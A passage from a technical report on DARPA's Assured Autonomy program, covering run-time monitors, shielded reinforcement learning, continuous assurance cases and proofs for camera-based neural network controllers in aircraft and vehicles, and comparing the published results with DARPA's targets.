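Run-time assurance can provide such evidence. Collins's proof for the taxiing aircraft doesn't depend on any guarantee about the network, so new weights don't invalidate it. HRL's steering theorems cover any controller that chooses only safe actions, so retraining the network didn't invalidate them either.

Cofer describes an ambitious goal for ASTM F3269, the standard Collins followed. The Federal Aviation Administration would accept the monitors and architecture as enough to let developers "evolve the complex function", along with its avionics and sensors, without recertifying the vehicle. ASTM promises somewhat less in the 2021 edition, which allows upgrades after initial certification in order to "minimize subsequent modifications" to the approval.

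Some monitors have to change when the network is retrained. Cofer's slides list several types, which depend to different degrees on a particular network. Monitors that check the aircraft's position on the runway or enforce fixed limits on the network's output work the same way after retraining. But a monitor that detects inputs on which the network is known to perform badly, or internal patterns that accompany its errors, may be out of date. Torfah and colleagues' first monitor learned to raise an alarm on sunny afternoons, when TaxiNet failed. Berkeley's retraining removed that weakness, so the monitor would have kept raising alarms for a fault that no longer existed.

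An upgrade can also take the aircraft outside the conditions that the guard covers. If a new network taxied at 14 meters per second instead of 10, the aircraft would need almost twice the distance to stop, and engineers would have to recalculate the monitor's thresholds. The guard also doesn't ensure that learning improves the network. If the network got worse, the aircraft might stay safe only because it kept stopping.

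### Revel: learning inside a verified shield

A guard designed before learning begins may block good actions that the network discovers later. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, present Revel, which updates the guard as well as the network. Revel combines four parts:

- The network f proposes an action for each state s.
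- The *shield* g is a simpler controller that divides the possible states into regions and uses a linear formula in each.
- The worst-case model P# gives a set containing every state that could follow an action.
- The invariant φ is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the vehicle never leaves under the shield's control.

The combined controller follows this rule:

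if P#(s, f(s)) lies entirely inside φ, use f(s); otherwise use g(s).

Suppose a vehicle must stay within 4 meters of a line. At each step, the controller chooses a sideways move, and the vehicle may also drift by up to 0.5 meters in either direction. The shield's move always halves the distance to the line. From 4 meters away, it brings the vehicle to within 2.5 meters even with the worst drift, so the 4-meter band is an invariant. At 3 meters, the network may move the vehicle 0.4 meters outward, because the vehicle would end up at most 3.9 meters away. If the network proposes moving 1 meter outward, the shield acts instead, because the vehicle could end up 4.5 meters away. The rule checks only the proposed action, so it works whatever the network's weights are.

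Engineers supply the first shield and its invariant by hand. Revel then repeats three steps:

1. *Lift*: it trains the network to imitate the shield.
2. *Update*: it improves the network by reinforcement learning. The shield and the invariant stay the same, so the safety proof still holds.
3. *Project*: it builds a new shield that imitates the improved controller. It splits one of the shield's regions in two and fits a linear formula to each half, using only formulas that a verifier can prove safe. It keeps the split if the new shield imitates the controller more closely. After several attempts, it computes an invariant for the best shield.

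None of these steps requires proving anything about the network. Anderson and colleagues report that the best available tools couldn't verify any of their networks within half an hour.

The team tested Revel on ten simulated control tasks and compared it with two other learning methods, DDPG and CPO. DDPG received a penalty for unsafe behavior, while CPO is designed to limit it. Each of these two violated the safety limits in eight of the ten tasks. The table shows six of the tasks.

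| Task | DDPG violations per run | CPO violations per run | Revel: time updating the network | Revel: time updating the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0 | 16 min | 2.6 h |
| Road with noise | 1,130 | 8,526 | 16 min | 3.6 h |
| Second obstacle task | 96 | 119 | 73 min | 6.0 h |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 22 min | 2 min |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 min | 1 min |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 73 min | 4.4 h |

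The counts cover only the two rival methods. For Revel, Anderson and colleagues rely on the proof. This safety did little to reduce performance, since Revel matched or beat DDPG in seven tasks. It also beat a version of itself with a fixed shield in four tasks, by a wide margin in two. Frequent interventions slow learning because the network learns nothing useful from actions it didn't choose.

Updating the shield took up an average of 87 percent of the time, excluding two tasks where the updates were very fast. A vehicle could hardly spend hours updating its shield during a mission, but it could keep its last verified shield and let only the network learn.

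Revel protects against changes in the network but not against unexpected changes in the surroundings. The team built each worst-case model by hand and kept it fixed, a limitation the team acknowledges. If the drift in the example doubled to 1 meter, the permitted move from 3 meters could take the vehicle to 4.4 meters, outside the safe band. The rule also needs an accurate measurement of the vehicle's state. If a learned camera network supplied that measurement, an update to that network could undermine the check.

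### Tracing the effects of a retrained steering network

Even when the guard is fixed, engineers have to find the claims in the assurance case that depend on the old network. Suppose they retrain a taxiing network with extra afternoon images. The aircraft has monitors like Collins's, and its cameras, top speed and network architecture stay the same. The figures in this example are invented.

| Claim | Evidence before retraining | What to do now |
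|---|---|---|
| The brakes stop the aircraft within 25 meters | Track tests | Keep the evidence |
| The position monitors are accurate to within 1 meter | GPS and camera tests | Keep the evidence |
| The aircraft stays on the pavement | A proof that allows any steering command | Confirm that its assumptions still hold |
| Small sensor errors never reverse a turn | A proof about the network | Prove it again |
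| The aircraft stays within 1.5 meters of the centerline in 99.9 percent of runs | 3,000 simulated runs without a failure | Repeat all the runs |
| The image monitor detects unfamiliar images | Scores on calibration images | Recalibrate with the new training data |
| Unnecessary stops are rare | Records from earlier missions | Collect new records |

At 30 seconds each, the 3,000 runs would take 25 hours of simulated taxiing. Repeating only the afternoon runs could miss new errors, because retraining can make a network worse in other conditions, as Berkeley found.

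A toolchain like Vanderbilt's can find these claims by following the links from the network. But a link shows only that a claim might be affected, and *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* cites a survey that found such analyses overly pessimistic. Here, the claim about staying on the pavement needs only a brief check. A missing link is more dangerous. If someone also recalibrated the camera for the new network, the conventional centerline detector might become less accurate, and without a link, the claim about it would go unchecked.

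*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests using contracts to avoid verifying the whole system again when a component changes. This works if the new component satisfies the same contracts and its outputs keep the same meaning. The second condition matters because a new network might, for example, report heading relative to north instead of the runway. The output would still be in degrees, but the controller would steer wrongly. Engineers can easily check that a component meets a contract limiting the steering angle, but they can't prove that it meets one requiring an accurate position estimate from every camera image.

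Engineers can also argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes this argument in its pattern for systems that keep changing. However, small losses in safety can go unnoticed. If each version fails in about 5 percent of 1,000 test runs, the measured difference between two versions has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so engineers could easily miss a real increase of 1 point. Ten such increases would raise the failure rate to 15 percent. Comparing each version with the first approved one would make this drift easier to see.

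### Reusing an old proof

When a proof no longer applies because the network has been retrained, parts of it can speed up the next proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a verifier that splits a verification problem into cases, as Marabou does, and starts from the old proof's cases when it verifies the retrained network. It still checks those cases against the new weights, so a successful result is a proof about the new network. Both networks must have the same architecture.

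Other methods reuse results between checks of a single network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times when the Marabou verifier stores combinations of active and inactive units that it has ruled out. These combinations stay ruled out if engineers narrow the question, for example by limiting a vehicle to dry roads, but may become possible if the network's weights change or the permitted conditions expand.

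The savings can also be small. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied a method that stores ranges of values at an inner layer from which the network always gives the right answer. A later proof can stop at that layer if its values lie inside the stored ranges. If this happens for a share ρ of the questions at layer k of L, the share of work saved, before overhead, is

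ρ × (L − k) / L.

For a seven-layer network with ranges stored after the second layer, a 60 percent match rate saves 43 percent of the work. A 10 percent match rate saves only 7 percent, which may be less than the work needed to prepare and check the ranges. Das and colleagues found that match rates vary widely with the training method. Their improved technique was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier one.

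### Continuous-assurance frameworks

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, published in late 2025, proposes a way to manage these changes across a system's life. Engineers label each claim with its monitor and the estimated cost of replacing its evidence. The monitor reopens the claim if an assumption fails or confidence falls below a set level. After an upgrade, an impact analysis classifies claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers then choose proof, simulation or manual review to restore each affected claim. They give priority to safety-critical claims and take the cost into account.

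The researchers built only the design-time part. When an engineer saves a file of required properties, their software runs a model checker called PRISM and generates a new argument for NASA's AdvoCATE. People still have to insert the labels and link the results from a second verification tool by hand. The illustrative example is a nuclear inspection robot that patrols four waypoints, and the basic check of its safety controller covers 209 states. The researchers leave learned components, working monitors and automated impact analysis to future work. The design could help engineers organize their response to a retrained network, but the example doesn't test that.

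Other recent work concentrates on confidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Kelly, 2026) uses a form of probability that records uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. This would help after retraining, when engineers have lost evidence of safety without gaining any evidence of danger. Ellis and colleagues had found that most assurance research concerned development and had called for more work on systems already in service.

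### Evidence from outside simulation

Some tools for updating assurance records are closer to practical use. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper, describes the Evidential Tool Bus, a framework for continuous software certification. Each time developers patch a system, the framework produces a timestamped assurance record for the certifying authority. The white paper reports civilian validation of the approach and rates it at technology readiness level 5 to 6 on a nine-level scale. Level 7 requires a prototype demonstration in an operational environment. The authority can use the record to see what changed, but still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

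Networks have also learned during real flights, although not in any demonstration the program published. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an adaptive controller, developed on an experimental aircraft over two decades, that uses a neural network to learn how the aircraft's motion differs from the model used to design the controller. A human safety pilot served as the recovery function. This is better evidence than any simulator result that a network can learn in flight, but it doesn't show that an automatic monitor and backup could replace the pilot.

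## Why networks that read camera images stayed unproved

A proof about any network has to state which inputs it covers. Boeing's avoidance planner reads eight numbers, so engineers can write down a range for each. TaxiNet reads camera images, and nobody has an exact formula for the images a camera can record from a given position. Researchers therefore replaced the camera with something they could describe exactly, such as a second neural network that generates runway pictures, and proved the aircraft safe with the replacement. None of the taxiing proofs establishes how closely the replacement matches a real camera, which has to be measured.

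### Safety in meters, input in pixels

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one control cycle of such a vehicle as

next state = D(x, C(P(x, e))).

Here x is the vehicle's state, such as its position and heading, and e is everything else that affects the image, including clouds, shadows and dirt on the lens. P is the camera, which turns x and e into an image. C is the network and controller, which turn the image into a command, and D is the vehicle's motion. Engineers know C exactly, including every weight in the network, and have good models of D, but they have no formula for P and no complete list of what belongs in e.

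A proof that had to cover every possible image would always fail. For an aircraft on the centerline, the set of all images includes a perfect picture of the runway from 8 meters to the left, and the network should steer right when it receives that picture. The proof needs a set that leaves out such pictures but still contains every picture a camera on the centerline might take.

Camera images also have too many pixels for a proof to check the inputs cell by cell, as the ACAS proofs did with relative positions and headings. If each pixel's brightness is divided into two intervals, even an image of 128 pixels gives 2^128 cells.

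### Small changes to one picture

Most proofs about image networks start from one photograph and show that small changes to its pixels don't change the network's answer. They don't address which images a camera could capture from a given position.

Vanderbilt's verifier, NNV, does this with *ImageStars*, which extend its star sets to pictures. An ImageStar describes a set of images as

image = c + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …,

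where c is the original photograph, each v is a pattern of pixel changes, and linear constraints limit the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on. If v₁ brightens the left half of the picture and a₁ can be anything from 0 to 0.1, the set contains infinitely many pictures. The convolutional layers of an image network compute weighted sums of neighboring pixels, so NNV can process c and each v separately. At ReLU units, it has to split the set or enlarge it slightly, as it does for other networks.

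NNV's developers applied the method to VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, and proved it robust in 574 seconds. No other network with a proof in Assured Autonomy was nearly as large. But the proof allowed a disturbance scale of only 2 × 10⁻⁸. Even as a fraction of a pixel's full range of 256 brightness levels, that is about five millionths of one level, far too small for a digital camera to record. Larger disturbances leave more units undecided, which increases the number of cases.

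Even if the proof covered larger disturbances, it would establish less than engineers need. The proof shows that the network gives similar outputs for nearly identical pictures, so if its output for the original is wrong, its outputs for the others may be wrong in the same way. A picture with an afternoon shadow is far outside any such set, because the shadow darkens whole patches by many brightness levels. Afternoon shadows caused TaxiNet to make errors in Berkeley's simulations.

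In 2020, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer tested how pixel changes affect the closed loop, using *adaptive stress testing*, an automated search for likely sequences of disturbances that end in failure. According to *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, they found sequences of noise that made a network steer the taxiing aircraft off the runway. The noise has to keep shifting the steering command in the same direction. Under the Stanford steering rule, holding the aircraft at an edge 10 meters from the centerline would take a constant offset of 7.4 degrees. Like other forms of falsification, the search can't prove safety, and it covers only noise, not changes such as skid marks or different light.

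### A network in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues at Stanford University produced the best-known taxiing proof, in the same paper that describes the noise search. NASA and the National Science Foundation funded it, not DARPA. The team built its replacement for the camera in several steps:

1. It collected 10,000 images in X-Plane from a 200-meter stretch of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 meters from the centerline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it.
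2. It cropped each image and reduced it to 8 by 16 gray pixels, the format that the Stanford version of TaxiNet reads. That makes 128 numbers, compared with 216,000 for Boeing's network.
3. It trained a *generative adversarial network*, which consists of two networks that compete. The generator draws a runway image for a given position and heading, and the discriminator tries to tell drawn images from X-Plane's.
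4. It trained a smaller generator to copy the first, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, because verification tools couldn't handle the original design.
5. It connected the small generator's output to TaxiNet's input and verified the two as one network.

The generator also has two *latent variables*, extra inputs for whatever position and heading don't determine about the image. Here they mostly control where the dashes of the centerline fall. The combined network therefore has four inputs, and a range for each one describes a set of images that nobody could write down directly.

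From there, the proof works much like the ones for the ACAS networks. The team divided positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each covering about 17 centimeters of position and half a degree of heading. For each cell, a verifier calculated the lowest and highest steering angles the combined network could produce, whatever the latent variables were. The aircraft taxis at 5 meters per second and has 5 meters between its front and back wheels, so its heading changes each second by roughly the steering angle. If the steering angle in a cell can be anywhere from 2 to 4 degrees to the left, the heading may change by 2 to 4 degrees in the next second, and the analysis has to follow every cell in that range.

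The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position, provided its initial heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near an edge and point outward, which probably can't turn back in time. The team also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, pointing up to 10 degrees off its direction, reaches a region near the center within 16 seconds and stays there. Neither result shows that the aircraft meets Boeing's requirement of staying within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

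These proofs cover infinitely many generated images, but they assume constant speed, wheels that don't slip, and a camera that never produces an image the generator can't. The generator produced flawed images when a latent variable was close to its limits of −1 and 1, so the team restricted the proofs to values from −0.8 to 0.8, which cover 64 percent of the possible combinations.

### Measuring what the generator leaves out

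To check the generator's coverage, the Stanford team calculated the closest image the generator could produce to each training image. The team measured distance as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The generator's *recall* is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of an image it can produce.

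The check exposed a bad generator, a small one that the team had also trained directly against the discriminator. It drew only views between the dashes of the centerline, so a proof with it would have covered a runway without dashes, and nothing in the proof would have revealed the problem. The generator that the team used matched the training images much more closely. Its worst match was a picture from near the limit of the covered states, in which the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle.

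The proof covers the drawn image, and the network could respond differently to the real one even when the two match closely. A distance of 1, spread evenly over 128 pixels, changes each pixel by about 9 percent of the range from black to white. Researchers could try to close this gap by proving the result for every image within a given distance of a drawn one. The Stanford team left the combination of drawn variation and pixel noise to future work.

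The check also used the images that had trained the generator, so it doesn't show how well the generator would match new ones. The training images were all simulated and came from 200 meters of one runway, and the study left other weather and times of day for later. If the generator never produces the runway marking that misled the Stanford network in Chakraborty and Bansal's simulations, no proof that relies on the generator can expose that failure.

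### Longer steps and larger images

The Stanford proof also over-approximated, because it paired every steering angle in a cell's range with every position and heading in the cell, and rounded the result up to whole cells after each control step.

Cai and colleagues reduced both errors. Their *composition* method treats the generator, the network and the aircraft's motion as one calculation, so each position keeps its own steering command, as in NNV's star sets. *Unrolling* joins several control steps into one larger network and rounds the result to whole cells only at the end. The table shows the effect on the taxiing problem, with the same number of cells as before.

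| Method | Cells reachable in two steps from one cell | Cells in the final region near the centerline |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford method | 55 | 661 |
| Composition, one step at a time | 40 | 383 |
| Composition, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 |

The aircraft and its network are the same in all three rows, so the whole difference is imprecision that the newer analysis removed.

The team then tried a harder problem, the emergency braking system on which Cai and Koutsoukos had tested their image monitor. The generator now produced images with 24 times as many values, and the controller used convolutional layers or, in a second version, the transformer layers common in current image networks. The team divided the range of the car's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. In simulations, the car collided when it started in 3,463 of these cells with the convolutional controller and 3,517 with the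 transformer.

| Steps analyzed together | Cells proved safe, convolutional controller | Cells proved safe, transformer controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 390 |
| 2 | 384 | 2,890 |
| 3 | 2,669 | 5,707 |

The zero in the first row comes from the rounding, and it applies even to cars that are almost stationary and almost 60 meters from the obstacle. Each cell is 0.6 meters long, and a car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 centimeters in a control step of a twentieth of a second. But a car at the front of its cell can cross into the next one, and the analysis then allows it to be anywhere in that cell, including the front. In the analysis, the car can therefore advance 0.6 meters per step until it reaches the obstacle.

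Slowing the controller from 20 braking decisions a second to 5 made it slightly worse but much easier to prove safe. The number of unsafe cells found in simulation rose by 4.4 percent, while the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7 to 3.5 percent.

Cai and colleagues say that safety with the generator "does not guarantee safety in the real world". Their braking proof also covers very little variation in the images, because each of its four latent variables stays within 0.01 of zero, compared with 0.8 in the taxiing proofs. They expect wider ranges, more latent variables and higher resolution to need further improvements. Three steps were already the practical limit for the braking controller, because the combined network grows with each step.

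### Camera geometry for landing

For a sufficiently simple scene, engineers can write the camera's formula after all. An ideal camera draws an object of width W at distance d with a width of

f × W / d

pixels, where f depends on the lens. With f = 1,000, a runway 45 meters wide spans 45 pixels from 1,000 meters away and 50 pixels from 900 meters. For every distance in between, the formula gives the exact width, so a proof can cover all of them without a single training image.

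Santa Cruz and Shoukry used such a model in 2022 for an aircraft that lands by camera. They turned the camera's geometry into a neural network with weights set by hand and joined it to the controller, much as the Stanford team joined its generator. Their version has the advantage that the relationship between position and picture comes from the camera's geometry rather than from training examples.

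The formula produces a very bare picture, with the edges of the runway but no fog, glare, worn paint or second runway crossing the first. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* objects that an exact mapping often doesn't exist in complicated real scenes, and Cai and colleagues make the same objection. Engineers also have to measure the camera itself. If its mount is 1 degree out of line, the runway shifts about 17 pixels to one side in the image, and from 1,000 meters away that looks the same as the aircraft being 17 meters off course.

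### Error rates in place of images

Another approach leaves images out of the analysis. Corina Pasareanu and colleagues at NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of York and Boeing replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is wrong. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* describes the method for a TaxiNet that takes full-size color images. The size of the table depends only on the number of possible answers, so the network can be any size.

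The team sorted the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, then compared the network's answers with the truth on 11,108 images. For the heading, the results were:

| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% | 2,101 |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

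The model checker PRISM then calculates the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, by straying more than 8 meters from the centerline, or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. For example, an aircraft on the centerline and pointing straight has about a 27 percent chance of turning right by mistake at the first decision, mostly because the network estimates that it points left. After that turn, there is about a 3.7 percent chance that the network's next estimates make the aircraft turn right again, past the 35-degree limit. Multiplying the two gives about a 1 percent chance that the aircraft breaks the limit after two decisions.

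PRISM's arithmetic is exact, so this part counts as proof. Its inputs are measurements, and the team explicitly assumes that the images are independent samples of what the aircraft will encounter and that those conditions don't change. The model also treats each error as independent of earlier ones, but on a real taxiway, a shadow that causes one mistake will probably still be there in the next image. If the network kept reporting "left" after the first mistake, the chance of breaking the limit would be about 9 percent instead of 1 percent.

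The team also used rules about activity inside the network to reject images it was likely to get wrong. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 percent passed. Among those, the share of correct headings rose from 70 to 76 percent and the share of correct positions from 62 to 66 percent, and the calculated risk fell. The aircraft takes another picture after each rejection and gives up after a set number in a row (ten in the published model). If the images were independent, ten rejections in a row would happen about 3 times in 100 million, but a stretch of skid marks could easily spoil ten consecutive pictures.

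To allow for sampling error, a second program calculated confidence intervals for the risk. It could complete no more than four steps within its two-hour limit, and it left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never reported "right" for an aircraft that pointed left, but zero cases in 2,101 images are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.14 percent.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, also from Pasareanu's group, describes software that calculates which network answers would keep the aircraft safe, without assuming anything about how the network behaves. For example, in the table method's model, suppose the aircraft is in the outermost band on the right and pointing straight. The network must not report that the aircraft is centered and pointing left, because the aircraft would then turn right and leave the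 taxiway. The method proves that any network meeting all such conditions keeps the modeled aircraft safe. Whether TaxiNet meets them again has to be measured. According to the error rates above, it would give the forbidden answer about 7 percent of the time in that position.

### Boeing's later taxi tests

Boeing continued developing automatic taxiing after Assured Autonomy, this time with a regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Their partnership announcement describes a system in which a learned component detects and classifies objects and markings, and a separate control subsystem operates the nosewheel, thrust and brakes "under pilot oversight". TaxiNet was divided the same way, so the control subsystem suits conventional verification, but the learned component lacks a specification, as TaxiNet's did. The learned component also has to recognize objects, and the aircraft's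 position and heading alone would not determine the right answer for that task.

The demonstrations took place in 2025 at Moffett Field, the airfield at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. NASA (2025) published its account on May 22. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* dates the demonstration to May, connects it to the EASA project, and describes the taxi and runway-safety systems as experimental and based on machine learning. Boeing (2025) doesn't mention machine learning in its June 10 report, which says a Cessna Caravan taxied back and forth on a runway with the pilots largely hands-off while engineers in a trailer sent it digital taxi instructions. The team digitally re-created the traffic of a busy airport because the real airfield was too quiet.

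Boeing doesn't report the number of runs, tracking errors or pilot interventions, and said in June that its engineers were still analyzing the data. It compares the system to an autopilot, with pilots constantly monitoring the aircraft and its surroundings. The tests are evidence that the company can run such a system on a real aircraft with people ready to take over, but they don't establish the missing link between positions and camera images.

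Boeing presented the project, called BEACON, in Cologne on August 28, 2025, according to the conference agenda (EASA, 2025). The presenters included Dragos Margineantu, who had worked on Boeing's collision-avoidance planner. The European Commission told attendees that aviation needs systems that are "explainable, reliable, and certifiable" (EASA, 2025).

Regulators are still working out what would count as enough evidence. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, reports uncertainty about how to use and certify learned components with confidence. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had yet to respond to the public comments in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The proposal covers systems that assist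 people or work cooperatively with them, a description that would fit automatic taxiing with a pilot monitoring. A planned second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

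## Results measured against DARPA's targets

In his 2017 slides for bidders, Neema included a table of targets for the size of the systems that teams could verify, the computing cost of monitors, the size of a dynamic assurance case and the number of physical trials still needed. He marked the table as for "illustration purposes" and told bidders to propose measures suited to their methods. A search turned up no final technical report from any team, and the papers and slides on the demonstrations don't use DARPA's measures. Results for all four targets therefore count as unreported, and the last column below gives only the nearest published figures.

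| Measure | State of the art in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system verified | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 simple learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 of medium complexity | 100 dimensions, 4–6 of high complexity | One network with 21 inputs, followed for 7 seconds |
| Monitoring overhead | – | 50% | 30% | 10% | 4% or 56%, depending on the comparison |
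| Pieces of conditional evidence | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Seven monitor outputs in one risk estimate |
| Physical trials | 10,000 to 100,000 | One-tenth | One-hundredth | One-thousandth | None |

### Counting dimensions

A dimension is one of the variables that describe a system's state, such as a vehicle's speed. The number of dimensions depends heavily on how a team carries out its proof. For the racing car, Verisig tracks the car's motion and one artificial variable for every neuron in the layer it is processing. With 64 neurons in a layer, the same proof could have a few dimensions or more than 64, depending on whether the artificial variables are counted. If they are, a proof with 128 neurons in a layer would exceed the Phase 3 target.

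Counting each network input as a dimension would make the results look even better against the target, but the number of dimensions is a poor measure of what a proof achieves. VGG16, the photograph classifier that Vanderbilt verified, takes about 150,000 input values, or 1,500 times the target, but the proof covered only changes too small for a camera to record.

The published proofs cover far fewer learned components than DARPA's target of four to six. Each of Pennsylvania's closed-loop proofs covers one network. *Case Study: Safety Verification of an Unmanned Underwater Vehicle* also analyzes a single network, which must keep the vehicle from hitting a stationary object. Vanderbilt's BlueROV2 software has at least three networks, for labeling sonar images, filtering sonar noise and diagnosing thruster faults, but Vanderbilt evaluated them by simulation rather than with a proof covering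 all three.

### What counts as overhead

Neema defined monitoring overhead as a share of "nominal system resource utilization", meaning everything the vehicle's computers do in normal operation. In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues use a much smaller baseline and report that their monitors take about as long to run as the networks they check.

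A monitor can miss DARPA's target when its running time is compared with the network's, yet meet it when compared with the interval between inputs. Vanderbilt's fastest image monitor took 2.2 milliseconds per image, and the network it guarded took 3.9. The monitor therefore took 56 percent as long as the network, which would miss even the Phase 1 target. But the camera supplied an image only every 50 milliseconds, and the monitor used 4 percent of that interval, well within the Phase 3 target. On an onboard computer ten times slower than Vanderbilt's desktop machine, the monitor would still take 56 percent as long as the network, but it would use 44 percent of the interval between images.

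Other monitors took more computing time. Vanderbilt's reachability check on the racing car could use 25 of every 50 milliseconds, which would only just meet the Phase 1 target. The monitors that supply ReSonAte's inputs lengthened each control cycle by about 800 percent.

### More evidence, fewer trials

The published examples monitor few conditions. Pennsylvania's proof for an underwater vehicle has two monitored assumptions, and ReSonAte's driving example uses seven monitor outputs. Vanderbilt's assurance case for the pipeline follower has about 100 blocks, but that total includes claims as well as evidence.

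Reaching 1,000 conditions would also make a safety claim fail more often if it needs every condition to hold. If each condition holds 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, the claim holds 99 percent of the time with 10 conditions, 90 percent with 100, and only 37 percent with 1,000. A large dynamic assurance case is therefore practical only if the vehicle loses just a small part of its permission to operate when a condition fails, as when wet roads limit a car to 30 km/h without stopping it.

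The last target would leave between 10 and 100 physical trials. One hundred trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. Showing that it is below about 0.03 percent takes 10,000 trials without a failure, so a team that ran only 100 would need proofs and simulations to supply the rest of the evidence. To measure the saving, a team would have to assure the same system to the same level with and without the new tools, and the published accounts describe no such comparison.

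The racing car shows that a few physical trials are valuable but can't replace many. Two networks with proofs crashed in 18 of 20 runs in the unaltered hallway. At that rate, two runs have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one crash. But a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would probably not appear in 100 runs.

### The cases compared

| Case | Input to the network | What the team proved | What the team tested | What software monitored | Real hardware |
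|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing: Boeing with Berkeley, Collins and SGT | Camera images | Correct response to the reported position, whatever the network does | Thousands of simulated runs; staged hazards on an aircraft | Position, unfamiliar images, chance of being near the centerline | Small aircraft on the ground |
| Collision avoidance: Boeing and Collins | Eight numbers | A few properties of single decisions | More than 10,000 simulated encounters; an unreported number in flight | Predicted separation under each plan | Two aircraft in flight |
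| Seafloor inspection: Northrop Grumman | Unreported | Unreported | An inspection mission, number of runs unreported | Operating conditions | Unclear |
| BlueROV2: Vanderbilt | Sonar images; 13 thruster and heading values | Nothing about the networks | 20 simulated thruster faults, three runs each | Unfamiliar inputs, collision risk, the path ahead | No |
| Pipeline controller: Pennsylvania | Distance and heading | A safe distance from the pipe for 30 seconds, from some starting states | 194 simulated runs | The proof's two assumptions | No |
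| Racing car: Pennsylvania | 21 lidar distances | No collision for 7 seconds, for 7 of 12 networks | 240 runs in a hallway | Nothing | One-tenth-scale car |
| MRZR: HRL | Lidar points; planned waypoints | Safe steering for an idealized vehicle; unlisted properties of the lidar network | Driving along planned paths, without published measurements | Deviation from the mathematical model | Off-road vehicle |

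The entry for Northrop Grumman's hardware is "unclear" because DARPA mentions only a "demonstration platform" for the underwater vehicle, and the program's rules allowed a platform to be a simulator. DARPA is more specific about the aircraft exercise, which it calls "live", and the MRZR test, which it calls a "physical system demonstration".

Only the racing car experiment combines a closed-loop proof about particular networks with runs of the same networks on hardware. In the other experiments with real vehicles, the proof left out the network (taxiing), may have covered a different network (collision avoidance) or assumed an idealized vehicle (the MRZR). The racing car experiment is therefore the most informative in the table, even though its vehicle was the smallest and crashed the most.

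### DARPA's claims and the published measurements

DARPA's 2020 account of Phase 1 doesn't mention any of the four targets. It describes three of the best results, which Neema singled out from "several examples of success", and doesn't report how the tools did elsewhere.

DARPA claims improvements in all three demonstrations but gives no figures for them. For taxiing, the closest measurements are Berkeley's success rates in simulation, and nobody published a comparable rate for the aircraft. Neema said in the same account that "important work" remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment.

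The later demonstrations are harder to assess. The 2017 schedule included one in Phase 2, due to end in January 2021, and a final "capstone" demonstration in Phase 3, due to end in April 2022. Boeing flew its avoidance planner in 2021, and Collins had described collision avoidance as Phase 2 work, so the program may have been running behind its original schedule. The search found no account of the capstone itself, or of later DARPA demonstrations under water or on land.

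*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists other kinds of output: a toolbox, workshops on AI safety, a competition for verifying neural networks, publications and international collaborations. The competition has lasting value because it lets outsiders compare tools on the same problems. But these outputs don't show how much safer any vehicle became, and according to the summary, challenges remain for safety-critical use.

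### Which tools remain in use

The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal has 26 entries, two of them for Scenic, and gives no release dates. The only release date found is March 16, 2023, which AbLECPS gives for Vanderbilt's ALC toolchain. That was almost a year after the program's planned end, during the extension of Vanderbilt's contract. The release includes instructions for running the toolchain without the graphical interface.

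For some other tools, there are more recent signs of use:

- NNV's developers entered it in the 2025 competition for verifying neural networks.
- Researchers published a faster way of running repeated Marabou checks in 2026.
- Researchers used NASA's AdvoCATE in a continuous-assurance prototype published in late 2025.

These signs show that people could still run the software, but not that its developers still fix faults or publish new versions. It remains unclear whether the portal's tools, including VerifAI, Verisig and ReSonAte, are maintained in 2026.

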